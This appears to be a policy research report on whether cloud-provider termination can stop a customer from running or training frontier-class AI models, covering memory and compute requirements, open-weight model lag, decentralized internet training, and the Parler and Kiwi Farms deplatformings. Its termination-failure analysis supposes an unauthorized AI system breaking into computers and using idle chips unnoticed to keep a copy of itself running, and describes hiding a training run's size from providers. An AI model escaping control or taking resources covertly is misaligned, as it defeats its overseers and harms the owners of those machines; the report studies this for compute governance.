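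Targon's encryption protects customers from the owners of the machines, but it also creates a more central weak point by giving two companies, Manifold Labs and Intel, more control. A machine's disk unlocks only after Manifold Labs' key server receives approval from Intel's attestation service. Validators can't skip this step, because only the key server has access to Intel's service. Manifold Labs also runs the software that assigns jobs to machines, so it can probably stop any job without asking the machines' owners. Intel could refuse to serve the key server, which would stop new machines from joining and existing ones from passing their next check.

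Akash's most popular AI service also depends on ordinary companies. AkashML runs open-weight models on the network, and developers can reach it through OpenRouter, a company that passes their requests to many AI providers. By early 2026, AkashML was handling 1.7 billion tokens, or pieces of text, a day through OpenRouter. Osuri says some AkashML users don't realize they are using Akash. OpenRouter could drop AkashML or close a developer's account as easily as any other online service.

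A customer who rents directly, with a wallet and the command-line software, is much harder to stop because every owner with a suitable machine would have to refuse. Akash's 61 providers are unlikely to all refuse, but only those with a suitable GPU free would need to, and there may be very few of them. Nanos and colleagues couldn't get an H200 when they asked for one, even though nobody had any reason to refuse them.

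## How much computing power a frontier-class model needs

The number of machines a customer must find after being cut off depends mainly on what it wants to do with the model. One copy of a very good open-weight model runs on one to four nodes. Training a new model takes thousands or tens of thousands of linked chips for months, and a company with millions of users may need more than a million chips.

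### Running one copy

A model runs at a useful speed only if all its parameters fit in the memory of the GPUs running it. The memory needed is

parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Working memory mostly stores results from text the model has already processed, so it grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations the model handles at once.

A trillion parameters stored at 8 bits (one byte) each take up about 1,000 GB. A node of eight Nvidia H200s has 1,128 GB of memory, or 141 GB per GPU, which leaves about 128 GB to spare, too little in practice. The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives 16 H200s as the minimum for running Kimi K2, a model of this size from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 8 bits with texts of 128,000 tokens.

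Storing each parameter in 4 bits halves the memory, usually with little loss of quality. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a compressed version of this French model runs on four B200 or B300 GPUs, or half a node. A trillion 4-bit parameters take about 500 GB of the 768 GB on four B200s, which leaves plenty of working memory.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model when its weights came out in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026). At 4 bits each, the parameters should take 1,400 GB, but Spheron puts the files at 1,561 GB, probably because some parts use more than 4 bits. A node of eight B200s has 1,536 GB of memory, which is 25 GB too little. A node of eight B300s has 2,304 GB and can hold the model, but only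 barely, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models.

Older chips also work if there are enough of them. The small cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s in four nodes, although vLLM's developers don't list the H100 among the chips for K3. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page posted measurements from running it on two H200 nodes. The parameters took up 103 GB of each GPU's 141 GB, and the software set aside about 8 GB for stored text. That was enough for roughly 309,000 tokens across all conversations, less than a third of the longest text K3 can handle.

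The table compares these setups. It counts a B200 or B300 as 2.27 H100e, based on Nvidia's rated 8-bit speeds.

| Model | Size of parameters, GB | Hardware | Total memory, GB | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2, 8-bit | About 1,000 | 16 H200s | 2,256 | 16 |
| Mistral Large 4, compressed | About 500, if 4-bit | 4 B200s | 768 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 | 8 B300s | 2,304 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 | 16 H200s | 2,256 | 16 |
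| Kimi K3 | 1,561 | 16 B200s | 3,072 | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 | 32 H100s | 2,560 | 32 |
| Kimi K3, further compressed | 861 | 8 H200s | 1,128 | 8 |

The last row comes from Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models. It warns that this version does measurably worse at long chains of reasoning. Someone who can find only one H200 node can therefore still run a weaker version of K3.

A small company can afford the rent. Spheron's spot price for eight B300s in November 2026 was $53.92 an hour, or about $39,000 for 30 days. Spot prices are usually lower because the provider can take the machines back. Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost $64 an hour. A company can also run Kimi K3 without help from Moonshot AI. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how the small company served the model to customers from the day of its release without a partnership deal.

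Stolen models may need more memory. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, but Vladimir Nesov guesses in the discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's Opus 4 models may use about 450 billion parameters for each token, out of roughly 3.6 trillion in total. At 8 bits per parameter, a model that size would fit on four H200 nodes or two B300 nodes. If he is right, a thief would have to rent about twice as much hardware as a K3 user, which is still a small order for a neocloud.

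### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Someone who loses access to a closed model but still has GPUs can switch to a somewhat less capable open-weight model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight model has trailed the best closed model by an average of about four months. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap averaged 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

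Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of 5 points on the same index on September 1. It also estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the research group METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This lag means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can.

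The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI found that the gap, by its own measure, had widened slightly between October 2025 and mid-2026. The gap also jumps with each release, so a measurement from a single date can be misleading.

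The average also hides large differences between tasks. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of the model, reports a score of 88.3% on a test of computer work in a text terminal, compared with 88.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On very hard exam questions, without tools, K3 scored 43.5% and Fable 5 scored 53.3%. Moonshot AI chose the tests and ran many of them itself, but SiliconANGLE reports that the independent firm Artificial Analysis also placed K3 just behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

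All these comparisons are with closed models that the public can use. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so open-weight models trail the best existing models by more than four months.

The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability is also falling. On a newer version of the terminal test, Mistral Large 4 scored 41% and K3 21%, according to a chart Mistral published with the release. Mistral's model has about a third of K3's parameters and fits on half a node. This is only one test, and Mistral picked it, but a few such releases over a year or two could let a single node do work that previously needed several.

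### Running many copies

One copy of a model can serve many user sessions at once because the GPUs process them together. The neocloud Lambda tested K3 on two B200 nodes with 32 sessions, each with an input of 8,192 tokens. They produced 298 tokens a second in total, or 9.3 per session, which is faster than most people read. The Hugging Face user's two H200 nodes handled 54 sessions with shorter texts, but at only 2.7 tokens a second each.

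These figures make it possible to convert a share of the world's chips into sessions. Chips without an itemized owner came to about 3.4 million H100e at the end of 2025. One percent of that is 34,000 H100e, or 4,250 nodes of eight H100s. The number of K3 copies that would fit on them depends on the type of chip:

| If all 34,000 H100e were | Chips | Memory, million GB | Copies of K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
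| H100s | 34,000 | 2.7 | 1,060 |
| H200s | 34,000 | 4.8 | 2,130 |
| B200s | 15,000 | 2.9 | 940 |
| B300s | 15,000 | 4.3 | 1,870 |

The counts differ by more than a factor of two because H100e leaves out memory. An H200 calculates no faster than an H100 but has 76% more memory. Memory is usually the tighter limit for models like K3, which use only a small share of their parameters for each token. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, which takes about 208 billion operations per token. At its rated 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second, one H100 could in theory produce more than 4,000 tokens a second, but just holding the parameters would take 20 H100s.

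At Lambda's rate of 32 sessions for every 16 B200s, 34,000 H100e could run about 30,000 sessions at once. That could support 30,000 AI agents working around the clock, or a chat service with about three million users if each had an answer in progress 1% of the time. The neoclouds' spare capacity, roughly estimated at 15,000 H100e in a given month, would support about 13,000 sessions.

Skilled operators could run many more. The vLLM developers report more than 2,000 tokens a second per GPU on Nvidia's GB300 systems with K3 configured for throughput. Lambda's test reached about 93 per GPU, counting both input and output tokens. But the most efficient setups need more machines in one place. Nvidia's instructions for running K3 as a full service call for 32 H200s, 48 GB200s or 16 GB300s, connected by fast links. A customer who rents vacant nodes from many small providers would probably get results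 closer to Lambda's.

Even with good engineering, the neoclouds' vacant machines couldn't replace the 1.2 million H100e that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic could pause research and training for a while and keep its main products running, but even that would take far more computing power than the vacant machines provide.

### Training a new model

Analysts usually measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. Many public estimates put the best models above 10²⁶ operations, which some laws also use as a threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most Claude models released that year had taken less than this, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish added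 that some had taken considerably less, and that the figure includes the later training that teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks.

An H100's top 16-bit speed is about 989 trillion operations a second, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If they average 40% of the top speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds ≈ 2.9 million GPU-days

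or about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. B200s would cut the number of chips to about 14,300. Doing the arithmetic in 8 bits could roughly halve it again, though developers have to take care that the lower precision doesn't spoil the training. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, the 16-bit run would cost about $165 million.

That is 3% of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The final run is a small part of the work, because a developer also has to try out ideas, repeat failed runs and generate training data. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. Someone without Anthropic's methods would therefore need more than 10²⁶ operations to match the model, plus computing power for experiments.

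The disclosure worries some people who want governments to monitor large clusters. backslashN thinks it undermines proposed international agreements that depend on finding every cluster large enough to train dangerous models. At CoreWeave's 2024 average of 1,472 watts per GPU, 32,500 H100s need 48 megawatts, about half the power of the 100-megawatt data centers that Sastry and colleagues considered easy to detect.

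Nesov says the computing power needed depends on how much training the dangerous abilities require. Anthropic's statement covers "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have taken more. He considers 3 × 10²⁶ operations possible for Claude Fable 5, which is about 97,500 H100s running for 90 days. But he thinks better methods since then may have cut the requirement for a model that good to about a third, which would bring it back to 10²⁶.

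A weaker but still useful model needs much less computing power. Mistral trained Large 4 on about 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to SnipVote's *Mistral’s new 1T model aims to leapfrog closed and open rivals* (2026), which carries AI-written summaries of a TechCrunch report. Running for 90 days at the same 40% efficiency, that many GPUs would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations if they were H100s, or 2.8 × 10²⁵ if they were B200s. So a developer could perhaps train one of the best open-weight models with a quarter or less of the computing power in the example above.

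Few companies outside the five hyperscalers had 32,500 H100e on one fast network at the end of 2025. CoreWeave very likely did, though its chips are spread over many sites. SpaceX did too, as Epoch AI estimates that its Colossus 1 alone holds about 300,000. If CoreWeave was larger than the next 15 US and European neoclouds combined, those 15 averaged under 57,000 each, usually over more than one site. A few of them probably had a large enough cluster, but most did not.

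More companies are reaching this size. The roughly 24,000 GB300 chips in a 50-megawatt contract, running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, could finish a 10²⁶-operation training run in about 54 days. Anthropic's $35 billion commitment to Lambda would be enough to rent about 340,000 H100s for five years at $2.35 an hour, and its $45 billion commitment to Nscale would be enough to rent even more. Once those machines are running, Lambda and Nscale should both have clusters big enough to train a frontier-class model. But Anthropic will be using them, so a customer that had been cut off could get them only if Anthropic gave them up.

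### When a cutoff fails

Adding up these needs and supplies gives a simple test. Termination fails to stop a customer when

Σ (*C* × *s* × *f*) > *N*

The sum covers every provider that has not refused the customer. *C* is a provider's capacity, *s* is the spare share of that capacity, *f* is the share of the spare machines that suit the task, and *N* is the capacity the customer needs. All capacities are in H100e. A machine can be unsuitable because it has too little memory, slow links or an owner who rents only to long-term customers.

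Nobody publishes *s* or *f*, so the table uses low and high values. The values of *s* are the low and high estimates of neoclouds' monthly spare capacity (0.4% and 2.25% of an assumed 2 million H100e), and the values of *f* are guesses. The first row of each pair uses assumptions that favor the provider that cuts the customer off, and the second uses assumptions that favor the customer.

| Target | *C*, H100e | *s* | *f* | Available | *N* | Does termination stop it? |
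| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large company | 2 million | 0.4% | 10% | 800 | 1.2 million | Yes |
| Large company | 10 million | 2.25% | 50% | 112,500 | 300,000 | Yes, at first |
| Person with a downloaded model | 200,000 | 0.4% | 10% | 80 | 32 | No |
| Person with a downloaded model | 2 million | 2.25% | 50% | 22,500 | 8 | No |
| AI system without permission | 200,000 | 0.4% | 10% | 80 | 32,000 | Yes |
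| AI system without permission | 2 million | 10% | 50% | 100,000 | 32 | No |

In the first row for the large company, all the hyperscalers refuse it and it wants to replace all its former computing power. In the second, providers with half the world's chips still accept it, and a quarter of its former computing power is enough for its most important services. Even then, it finds only about a third of what it needs.

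That result assumes that spare capacity comes in small pieces, but sometimes a whole data center becomes available at once. The Colossus 1 lease gave Anthropic about as much computing power as the company in the second row needs, and a terminated company with enough money could look for a similar deal. A government trying to stop it would have to watch the owners of whole data centers as well as clouds with a few vacant nodes.

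Termination fails for a person with a downloaded model even in the first row, where neoclouds with 90% of the capacity refuse and few of the remaining machines are suitable. Running K3 on four H100 nodes takes 32 H100e. Under the same assumptions, the refusals would work only if the providers that still accept the customer held less than 80,000 H100e, which means neoclouds with more than 96% of the capacity would have to refuse. If the customer then switched to the compressed version, which needs only 8 H100e, the required share would rise to 99%. The customer could also look outside the neoclouds, for example on Vast.ai, which may have listed about 600 H100e of suitable chips in November.

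Whether an AI system can get enough computing power depends on how much it needs. In the first row, the system needs 32,000 H100e to run 1,000 copies of itself at 32 H100e each, which is close to what a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations requires. If it has to rent like any other customer and most providers refuse, it falls far short. In the second row, it needs to keep only one copy running and breaks in instead of renting. Its spare share is then the proportion of chips it can use without anyone noticing, including idle chips that belong to paying customers. The 10% in the table is an assumption, since no survey has measured that proportion, but a single copy needs so little that the result would be the same at 0.01%.

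A customer who wants to train a model has to find most of the chips in one place, which is harder than finding them across several sites. At the high estimate, neoclouds have the equivalent of 45,000 H100s free in a month. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would need 72% of that capacity to be on one network, which is very unlikely. A year-long run would need only about 8,000 H100s, but the best models would be more capable by the time it finished.

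Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the number of tokens the world can generate was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. If that continues, providers may have even fewer vacant machines, which would hurt a large company far more than a person who needs one node.

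## Whether scattered GPUs can work as one

A customer who has lost its account may find plenty of GPUs for rent, but not enough of them in one building. That used to make training a model impossible, because the machines had to exchange more data than any network outside a data center could carry. Several groups have since trained language models over ordinary internet connections. The largest of these runs used about 5 × 10²³ operations, 1/200 of the 10²⁶ taken as the measure of a frontier-class model.

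### Why training needs fast links

The simplest way to train on many machines is data parallelism. Each machine holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. At every step, it calculates how each parameter should change, and the machines average their results so that all the copies stay identical. Each machine's results contain one number per parameter, so at every step the machines exchange updates as large as the model.

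Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through an example with 671 billion parameters, the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. At 32 bits per number, sending and receiving one update takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits

At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a single exchange would take about eight days. Training the model took about 235,000 steps, so with one exchange per step, the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

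Links between nodes in a data center carry tens of gigabytes per second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. One link at 50 gigabytes per second would finish the same exchange in under two minutes, and hundreds at once would need less than a second. All the machines have to finish before the next step can start, so one slow connection delays them all.

### Many steps, then one exchange

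Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo in 2023 that makes these exchanges much rarer. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe a round of it:

1. Every participant starts with the same parameters, θ, and its own share of the data.
2. Each trains alone for *H* steps and ends up with slightly different parameters, θₘ.
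3. Each calculates how far it has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The participants average these differences and use the average to update θ. In the simplest version, the new θ is θ − α × (average Δ), where α sets the size of the update.
5. Everyone starts the next round from the new θ.

Participants that run 500 training steps per round exchange data 500 times less often than if they did so after every step. Epoch AI reports that quality fell only slightly at that setting in the original experiments.

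Participants can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name whose participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each update was divided into blocks of 4,096 numbers, and participants sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each participant recorded what it left out and added most of it to its next update, so small changes were eventually sent too. Together, the compression and the less frequent exchanges cut traffic by a factor of about 4,400.

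The main drawback is that the model learns less efficiently as the number of participants grows. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as many operations as a single cluster to get the same result.

### Splitting a model between machines

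DiLoCo requires every participant to hold the whole model, plus several extra numbers per parameter for training, so Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight B200s. Someone with a single gaming card can take part only if each machine holds just a few of the model's layers. The machines then pass their intermediate results, called activations, from one group of layers to the next, and pass corrections back.

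Avraham and colleagues at the startup Pluralis Research trained a model called Pluralis-8B this way. For a 4,096-token text, the activations between two groups of layers come to 671 million bits, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. The researchers designed the model so that about 51 numbers per token, instead of 5,120, could represent each layer's output, which cut the transfer to about 0.03 seconds.

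Slow connections delay bigger models less when developers split them this way. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data to send but quadruples the calculation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

Pluralis still needed some averaging because several machines worked on each group of layers. Every 20 steps, these machines averaged a random 5% of their parameters while training continued.

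### The largest runs over the internet

The table lists the main published runs. The operation counts for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token of training text.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Operations | Machines at one time | Who could join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s | Approved participants |
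| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 17 participants on average, with at least 8 B200s each | Anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 outside machines and 44 of Pluralis' own | Anyone who passed the checks |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these internet-trained models and comes closest to matching models from ordinary data centers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience scored 24.2%, about what random guessing would get. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had almost twice as much training text as Covenant-72B, scored 65.6% on MMLU but did better on a test of common-sense reasoning, with 84.3% to Covenant-72B's 80.6%. LLaMA-2-70B dates from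 2023, so the best internet-trained model had only caught up with a data-center model almost three years old.

Covenant AI trained the model on its network, Templar, part of the Bittensor blockchain. Participants joined without approval, and at least 70 different ones contributed. To catch cheating, a validator measured how much each update improved the model on a small sample of text. An update that helped more with random text than with the participant's assigned text got a negative score, since the participant had probably copied it. On average, 24 participants submitted updates and the network used 17.

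Few of these participants could have been working from home, since eight B200s normally come in a data center server. Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, with download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second. But their compression figures imply that each update was about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of those in 70 seconds would take more than 4 gigabits per second. The numbers would roughly fit if the 500-megabit limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs. Either way, the run probably depended on connections much faster than a home's.

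Pluralis deliberately chose weaker hardware, admitting only gaming and workstation cards and one similar data center card, the L40S. The 330 outside machines that took part over 40 days had a median download speed of 703 megabits per second and a median main memory of 504 gigabytes. Gaming PCs have far less memory than that, so many of these "consumer" GPUs were probably in professionally run servers.

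The machines in the Pluralis run, including Pluralis's own, had a combined rated speed equal to about 40 H100s. They processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated speed as an H100 cluster training a similar model. The final training error was slightly higher than in a centralized comparison run. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines and connections but not the effect of compression.

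Scattered machines may be better suited to the later training that teaches an already trained model to reason. In this stage, many machines generate attempts at problems, and a smaller group uses the scored attempts to update the model. The attempts can come from a version a few updates old, so slow connections matter less. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to train INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause was unclear. Prime Intellect then trained the next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

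### Serving a model from scattered machines

Machines that are each too small for a trained model can also run it together. Each holds some of the layers, and every new token has to pass through all the machines before the next can start. Kimi K3's 1,561 gigabytes of parameters would need at least 49 RTX 5090 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. If each hop between homes took 30 milliseconds, one token would take about 1.5 seconds and a 500-token answer about 12 minutes, not counting the time spent on calculation.

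The machines can serve other sessions while a token travels between them, so total output can still be reasonable. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed *DeServe* to do this. A message takes about 60 milliseconds to cross the US, and they found that ordinary software lost 58% of its output when the machines were that far apart. DeServe keeps more batches in progress to fill the waiting time, and moves stored text to the computers' main memory to make room for them. On slow networks, it produced 6.7 to 12.6 times as much output as existing software.

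Wu and colleagues also calculated how fast eight GPUs must work to pay for themselves at $0.90 per million tokens, a commercial price for a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Source of eight GPUs | Cost per hour | Tokens per second to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud (L4) | $13.88 | 4,283 |
| Runpod (RTX 4090) | $5.52 | 1,704 |
| io.net (RTX 4090) | $3.69 | 1,139 |
| Owners paid what mining would earn (RTX 4090) | $0.35 | 108 |

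The very low cost of scattered GPUs in the last row holds only while mining pays badly. In June 2026, Pearl paid miners roughly $1.70 an hour for the work of eight RTX 3090s, an older and slower card.

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) introduce a newer system, BloomBee, in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*. In a preliminary test with older software, they ran a 30-billion-parameter model on three GPUs in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Sending data between the sites took 57% of the time, compared with 18% in a data center. BloomBee compresses this data and sends one batch while calculating the next. With GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada, it produced 108 tokens per second, 21% more than the older software. On simulated links of 20 megabits per second, it produced 67 tokens per second.

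Those totals cover 32 sessions, so each user on the cross-continent setup would get about 3.4 tokens per second, slower than most people read. Both Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues therefore focus on work that can wait, such as processing large collections of documents. The setup may not be cheap either. At the $0.56 per GPU-hour that Chen and colleagues assume, generating 108 tokens per second costs $4.30 per million tokens. That is almost five times the commercial price that Wu and colleagues quote for a model more than twice as large, although that price also covers input tokens.

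Other researchers are trying to shorten the delays. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) chooses a chain of machines for each request, combining layers from different copies of the model according to which machines are free. The team reports shorter delays and higher output than earlier systems on real volunteers' machines. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a way to generate a whole passage in one trip through the machines instead of one token per trip. This works only for models trained in a special way, which Toth and Oprisa have done only at small scale, so it would not speed up Kimi K3.

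Someone who can rent even one suitable node has little reason to use any of these systems. They matter more to someone every owner of such nodes has turned away, or to an AI system that has broken into many small computers.

### Does scattered training undo the chokepoint?

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes the worry that governments will lose track of who can train frontier models if companies no longer need huge data centers. Supporters of scattered training welcome the prospect. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, argues that people usually describe the race as a contest between the US and China and overlook a third competitor.

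Kryś and colleagues think people in this debate often confuse what they call distributed training, where one organization coordinates several sites, with decentralized training, where many independent owners contribute machines and nobody is in charge.

A single customer could hide the size of a training run from its cloud providers by distributing the run among them. Regular bursts of traffic between the clouds might reveal the run, but INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged updates only about every 38 minutes, and a customer could vary the timing to hide the pattern. Providers would probably have to compare records to notice.

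Spreading a run out also protects it from termination. Douillard and colleagues developed a version of DiLoCo in which a central program, called the syncer, combines whatever updates arrive without waiting for missing participants. They designed it for hardware failures, but a customer who lost one of eight cloud accounts could likewise continue with the other seven. The syncer needs no GPUs, so the customer could run it almost anywhere.

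Kryś and colleagues warn that a decentralized training network whose members coordinate directly might have no obvious point of intervention, though they noted in 2025 that no training system had become fully decentralized. The two open runs of 2026 weren't fully decentralized either. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at the internet company Cloudflare, which could have interrupted the run by closing them. Pluralis kept the model's first and last layers on 24 of its own machines, so switching those off would have stopped the training. It could also expel any machine by not renewing its short-lived credential. These dependencies made the runs easier to manage, and later projects may find ways around them.

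Kryś and colleagues argue that such methods do not make compute governance obsolete, because a developer who spreads chips across many sites still needs just as many of them. Large companies can also adopt any method that works, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports having already trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard and colleagues found that their method matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. Spreading training across sites can also help companies get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* suggests building smaller data centers near power plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare and running them as one cluster. Data centers that large would still be easy to find.

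The point about large companies explains why they will probably stay ahead, but a terminated customer doesn't need to be ahead of Google to cause harm. The amount of computing power is the more serious obstacle. Suppose a customer rented all of the neoclouds' spare capacity, roughly estimated at 15,000 H100e, and kept it for 90 days. That is equivalent to about 800 participants of the minimum size in the Covenant run. Judging by its round times, that run used about 22% of its chips' rated 16-bit speed. At the same efficiency, the customer would get

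15,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.22 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

If the efficiency loss that Epoch AI describes continued up to 800 participants, their combined computing would be equivalent to only about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in a single cluster. That is more than ten times what Covenant-72B used, but less than the lowest estimate for Mistral Large 4. Covenant's software would also need changes, because each participant downloads everyone else's update. With 800 participants, the downloads would take about 50 minutes per round at 4 gigabits per second, compared with 20 minutes of computing. A central server could average the updates first, but a provider could shut down that server too.

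A volunteer network might gather more computing power. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached a peak speed that would allow about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Epoch AI estimated that the money invested in Bitcoin mining equipment would pay for a data center able to perform 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Volunteers are also easy to find on a small scale. Pluralis received requests from 612 internet addresses and admitted machines from only 208. Epoch AI still thinks decentralized projects are unlikely to assemble frontier amounts of computing power this decade.

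Epoch AI found that the computing used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Growth has been slower lately. Covenant-72B used eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1 did about 16 months earlier, or close to fivefold a year. Internet runs would reach 10²⁶ operations in about mid-2029 at that rate, or around the start of 2028 at the older one. A group using scattered GPUs could then train a model comparable to many of the leading ones of 2026, though companies with their own data centers will probably have much better models by that time.

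## What happens after a provider cuts someone off

There is no well-documented case yet of a cloud provider permanently cutting off a large AI developer. The best evidence about what follows a termination comes from websites, blockchain operators and criminal services that lost their hosts. Most came back within days or weeks, usually with fewer users.

### Parler's five weeks offline

In early January 2021, the social network Parler, popular with US conservatives, had about 15 million accounts and ran on AWS. On January 9, three days after supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol, AWS told Parler by email that it would suspend all services at the end of the next day, because Parler had no effective way to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler had less than two days to find another host, and its site went offline on the night of January 10.

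Parler sued and asked a judge to order AWS to restore its service. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) explains why she refused. Parler claimed that AWS owed it 30 days to fix the problem, but the next clause of the contract let AWS suspend or terminate a customer in breach as soon as it gave notice. Parler didn't deny that some of its users' posts broke AWS's rules. The order adds that the First Amendment restrains only governments, so a private company may refuse to serve a customer whom the US government could not silence.

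*Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that Parler was relying on a Russian-owned service for a bare-bones web presence. Parler returned on February 15, after 35 days, but without its older posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021). The new host was SkySilk, a web infrastructure company near Los Angeles. WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* describes a very slow site that accepted no new users and didn't seem to work on phones. Apple and Google had also removed Parler from their app stores, so AWS was not the only cause of these losses.

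The cutoff also changed how Parler operated. Its board fired the chief executive, and the company promised to remove posts that incited violence, using software and human moderators. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) reports that posts by existing users became significantly less toxic after the new rules, although some users had moved to other fringe sites. However, *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) cites evidence that Amazon's ban did not reduce Parler users' overall use of fringe platforms.

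### Kiwi Farms and the companies that dropped it

Parler depended on one large host, but Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harass people online and offline, had years of practice at replacing its providers. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) reports that hundreds of companies that rent out virtual servers banned the forum between 2014 and 2019 without reducing its overall activity.

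In August 2022 a campaign on Twitter began pressing larger companies to act. Cloudflare, which protected the forum against attacks that flood a website with traffic, dropped it on September 3. The forum switched to a Russian competitor, which dropped it two days later, and then to a third company, which dropped it on September 15. Some of the world's largest internet carriers later blocked its traffic too. All these companies were responding to the same publicity, so their decisions were not independent. A customer in the news can lose several providers within two weeks, even if each would have accepted it a month earlier.

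The forum was completely offline from September 19 to 26 and from October 23 to 29, a total of 15 of the 120 days between Cloudflare's decision and the end of the year. It settled on a hosting company its owner had founded. Posts, active users and visits fell by about half. Around 87% of the casual users left, but about half of the most active members stayed. For a few weeks, some newcomers were more abusive than the old members.

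Fong-Jones (2023), in *Reverse engineering hate*, replied for the campaigners that four months was too short to judge an effort that would take years. Over 16 months, 12 volunteers persuaded 42 providers to drop the forum, about one every 12 days. They spent thousands of hours and about £100,000 on lawsuits, not counting free legal help. The forum's later history partly supports Fong-Jones. Vu and colleagues note that it moved mainly to the dark web between May and July 2023, and that its return to the ordinary web was unstable. But it still existed, and most people who want to stop a customer won't have that many volunteers or that much time.

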